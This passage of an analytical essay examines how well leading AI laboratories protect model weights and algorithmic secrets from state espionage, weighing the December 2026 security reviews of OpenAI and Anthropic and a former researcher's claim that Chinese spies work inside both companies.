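The step from level three to level four is the most relevant to espionage, because level three is designed to stop criminals and dishonest employees and level four to stop state services. The scale also becomes less certain at that step, since RAND found that its experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do. Level five is harder still to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for implementing it, describes protection that "could plausibly" stop attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything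 publicly known.

These levels measure only how well a laboratory protects its weights, so one that scores well could still lose algorithmic secrets through a forum that every employee can read. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate set of five levels for algorithmic secrets. The third level requires a company to classify its secrets formally and divide them among groups of staff who need to know them. The top two could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel, and some of the measures might take years to prepare.

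### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. On RAND's definitions, a company at that level can probably keep out criminal syndicates but can't rely on stopping skilled hackers who work for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. The reviews also warned that the companies' most advanced models could be catastrophically dangerous if stolen.

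Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave the newspaper a similar assessment on the record. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

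Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because reviewers who can't inspect a company's systems may miss protections the company keeps secret or weaknesses it doesn't know about. RAND itself calls it "challenging and even controversial" to judge which real systems meet its requirements.

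But the objection doesn't affect the main finding much, because Anthropic had already conceded most of it. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. It described sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. Anthropic may disagree with the reviewers about whether it has reached level three, but it does not claim to be safe from the best state hackers.

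OpenAI's position is less clear. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the Financial Times report. Constantin quotes OpenAI telling the Financial Times in November that it took the protection of its technology seriously, but OpenAI was responding to an earlier article and did not mention RAND's levels.

Some summaries of the report are misleading. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) correctly says in its introduction that the companies lack sufficient protection against government hackers, but its online description calls RAND's level three "required". RAND wrote that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a set of rules to comply with. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) applies the rating to the laboratories and the warning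 about hackers to their systems. But RAND's levels apply to systems, and a company may guard its newest model more closely than an old one, so a single rating for a whole company is a simplification.

According to Mehta, Rosen also said the companies might hesitate to improve their security because doing so could slow their research. They would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and its specialists' expertise. A company that doesn't know which attackers are interested in it will find it hard to judge how much research speed to give up for security.

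None of this is evidence that a state has stolen a model. The ratings suggest that a capable state service would have a good chance of stealing one if it seriously tried, but they don't show that any has tried. Such a service has a limited number of skilled teams, which it also needs for targets such as governments, arms manufacturers and telephone networks. It may also have easier ways to get what it wants from a laboratory.

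The distillation campaigns are some evidence against a theft, because they make it less likely that the companies Anthropic accused had Claude's weights. Alibaba, for example, would have had little reason to send Claude so many requests, through accounts that Anthropic kept closing, if it could run a copy of the model on its own computers. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which could have stolen a model and kept it for its own use.

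### Insiders' estimates

Current and former employees can know about incidents that their companies never disclosed, so their claims deserve attention. In October 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was 90% certain that China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported on 7 October that he had also said China could hack American AI companies and steal their technology. The newspaper lists the PBD Podcast among the story's subjects.

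Bhutia and Mathrubhumi report the percentage without explaining how Coxon arrived at it. It could rest on something he saw at Anthropic, on conversations with colleagues, or on the general argument that China would be foolish not to try. An incident he had witnessed would be new evidence and deserve much more weight than the general argument, which anyone could make. He was not reacting to public news of the recorder at OpenAI, because the FBI made its arrest two days after the newspaper story. That case doesn't confirm his claim either, since it has no reported link to China.

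Coxon did not work at Anthropic for long. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial stake in making the company sound important. That removes one reason to doubt him, but his short stay gave him less time to learn about secret investigations. A company normally limits knowledge of a suspected spy to a few security staff and executives, partly so that the suspect doesn't hear about it. A job at Anthropic also doesn't explain his confidence about OpenAI. He had become a prominent critic of the AI industry by then, and a claim about spies would support his warnings.

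A figure of 90% can still be reasonable without inside information, because the claim is true if a large company has even one spy. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with the same small, independent chance of secretly working for China. (These numbers are also invented.) If the chance is one in 2,000, the probability of at least one spy is 1 − (1,999/2,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. At one in 20,000 it is 22%, and at one in 200,000 it is under 3%. The answer depends almost entirely on this rate, which nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, can estimate well.

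The word "spy" also covers very different people, from a trained intelligence officer in a research team to an employee who once answered a relative's questions about work. A company of that size is much more likely to have the second kind, who would probably do less damage. Coxon's estimate would be right in either case, and it doesn't cover whether the person could access the weights or had passed anything on.

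Former employees are usually more reliable about what they could observe directly, such as who could open which documents or whether anyone checked the meeting rooms. OpenAI employees made complaints of this kind to Reuters about the company's security. Several people described similar problems, and the company could answer by explaining what it had changed. Coxon's claim would be easier to assess if he said what he had seen, or if the companies published how many of their staff had reported a suspicious approach.
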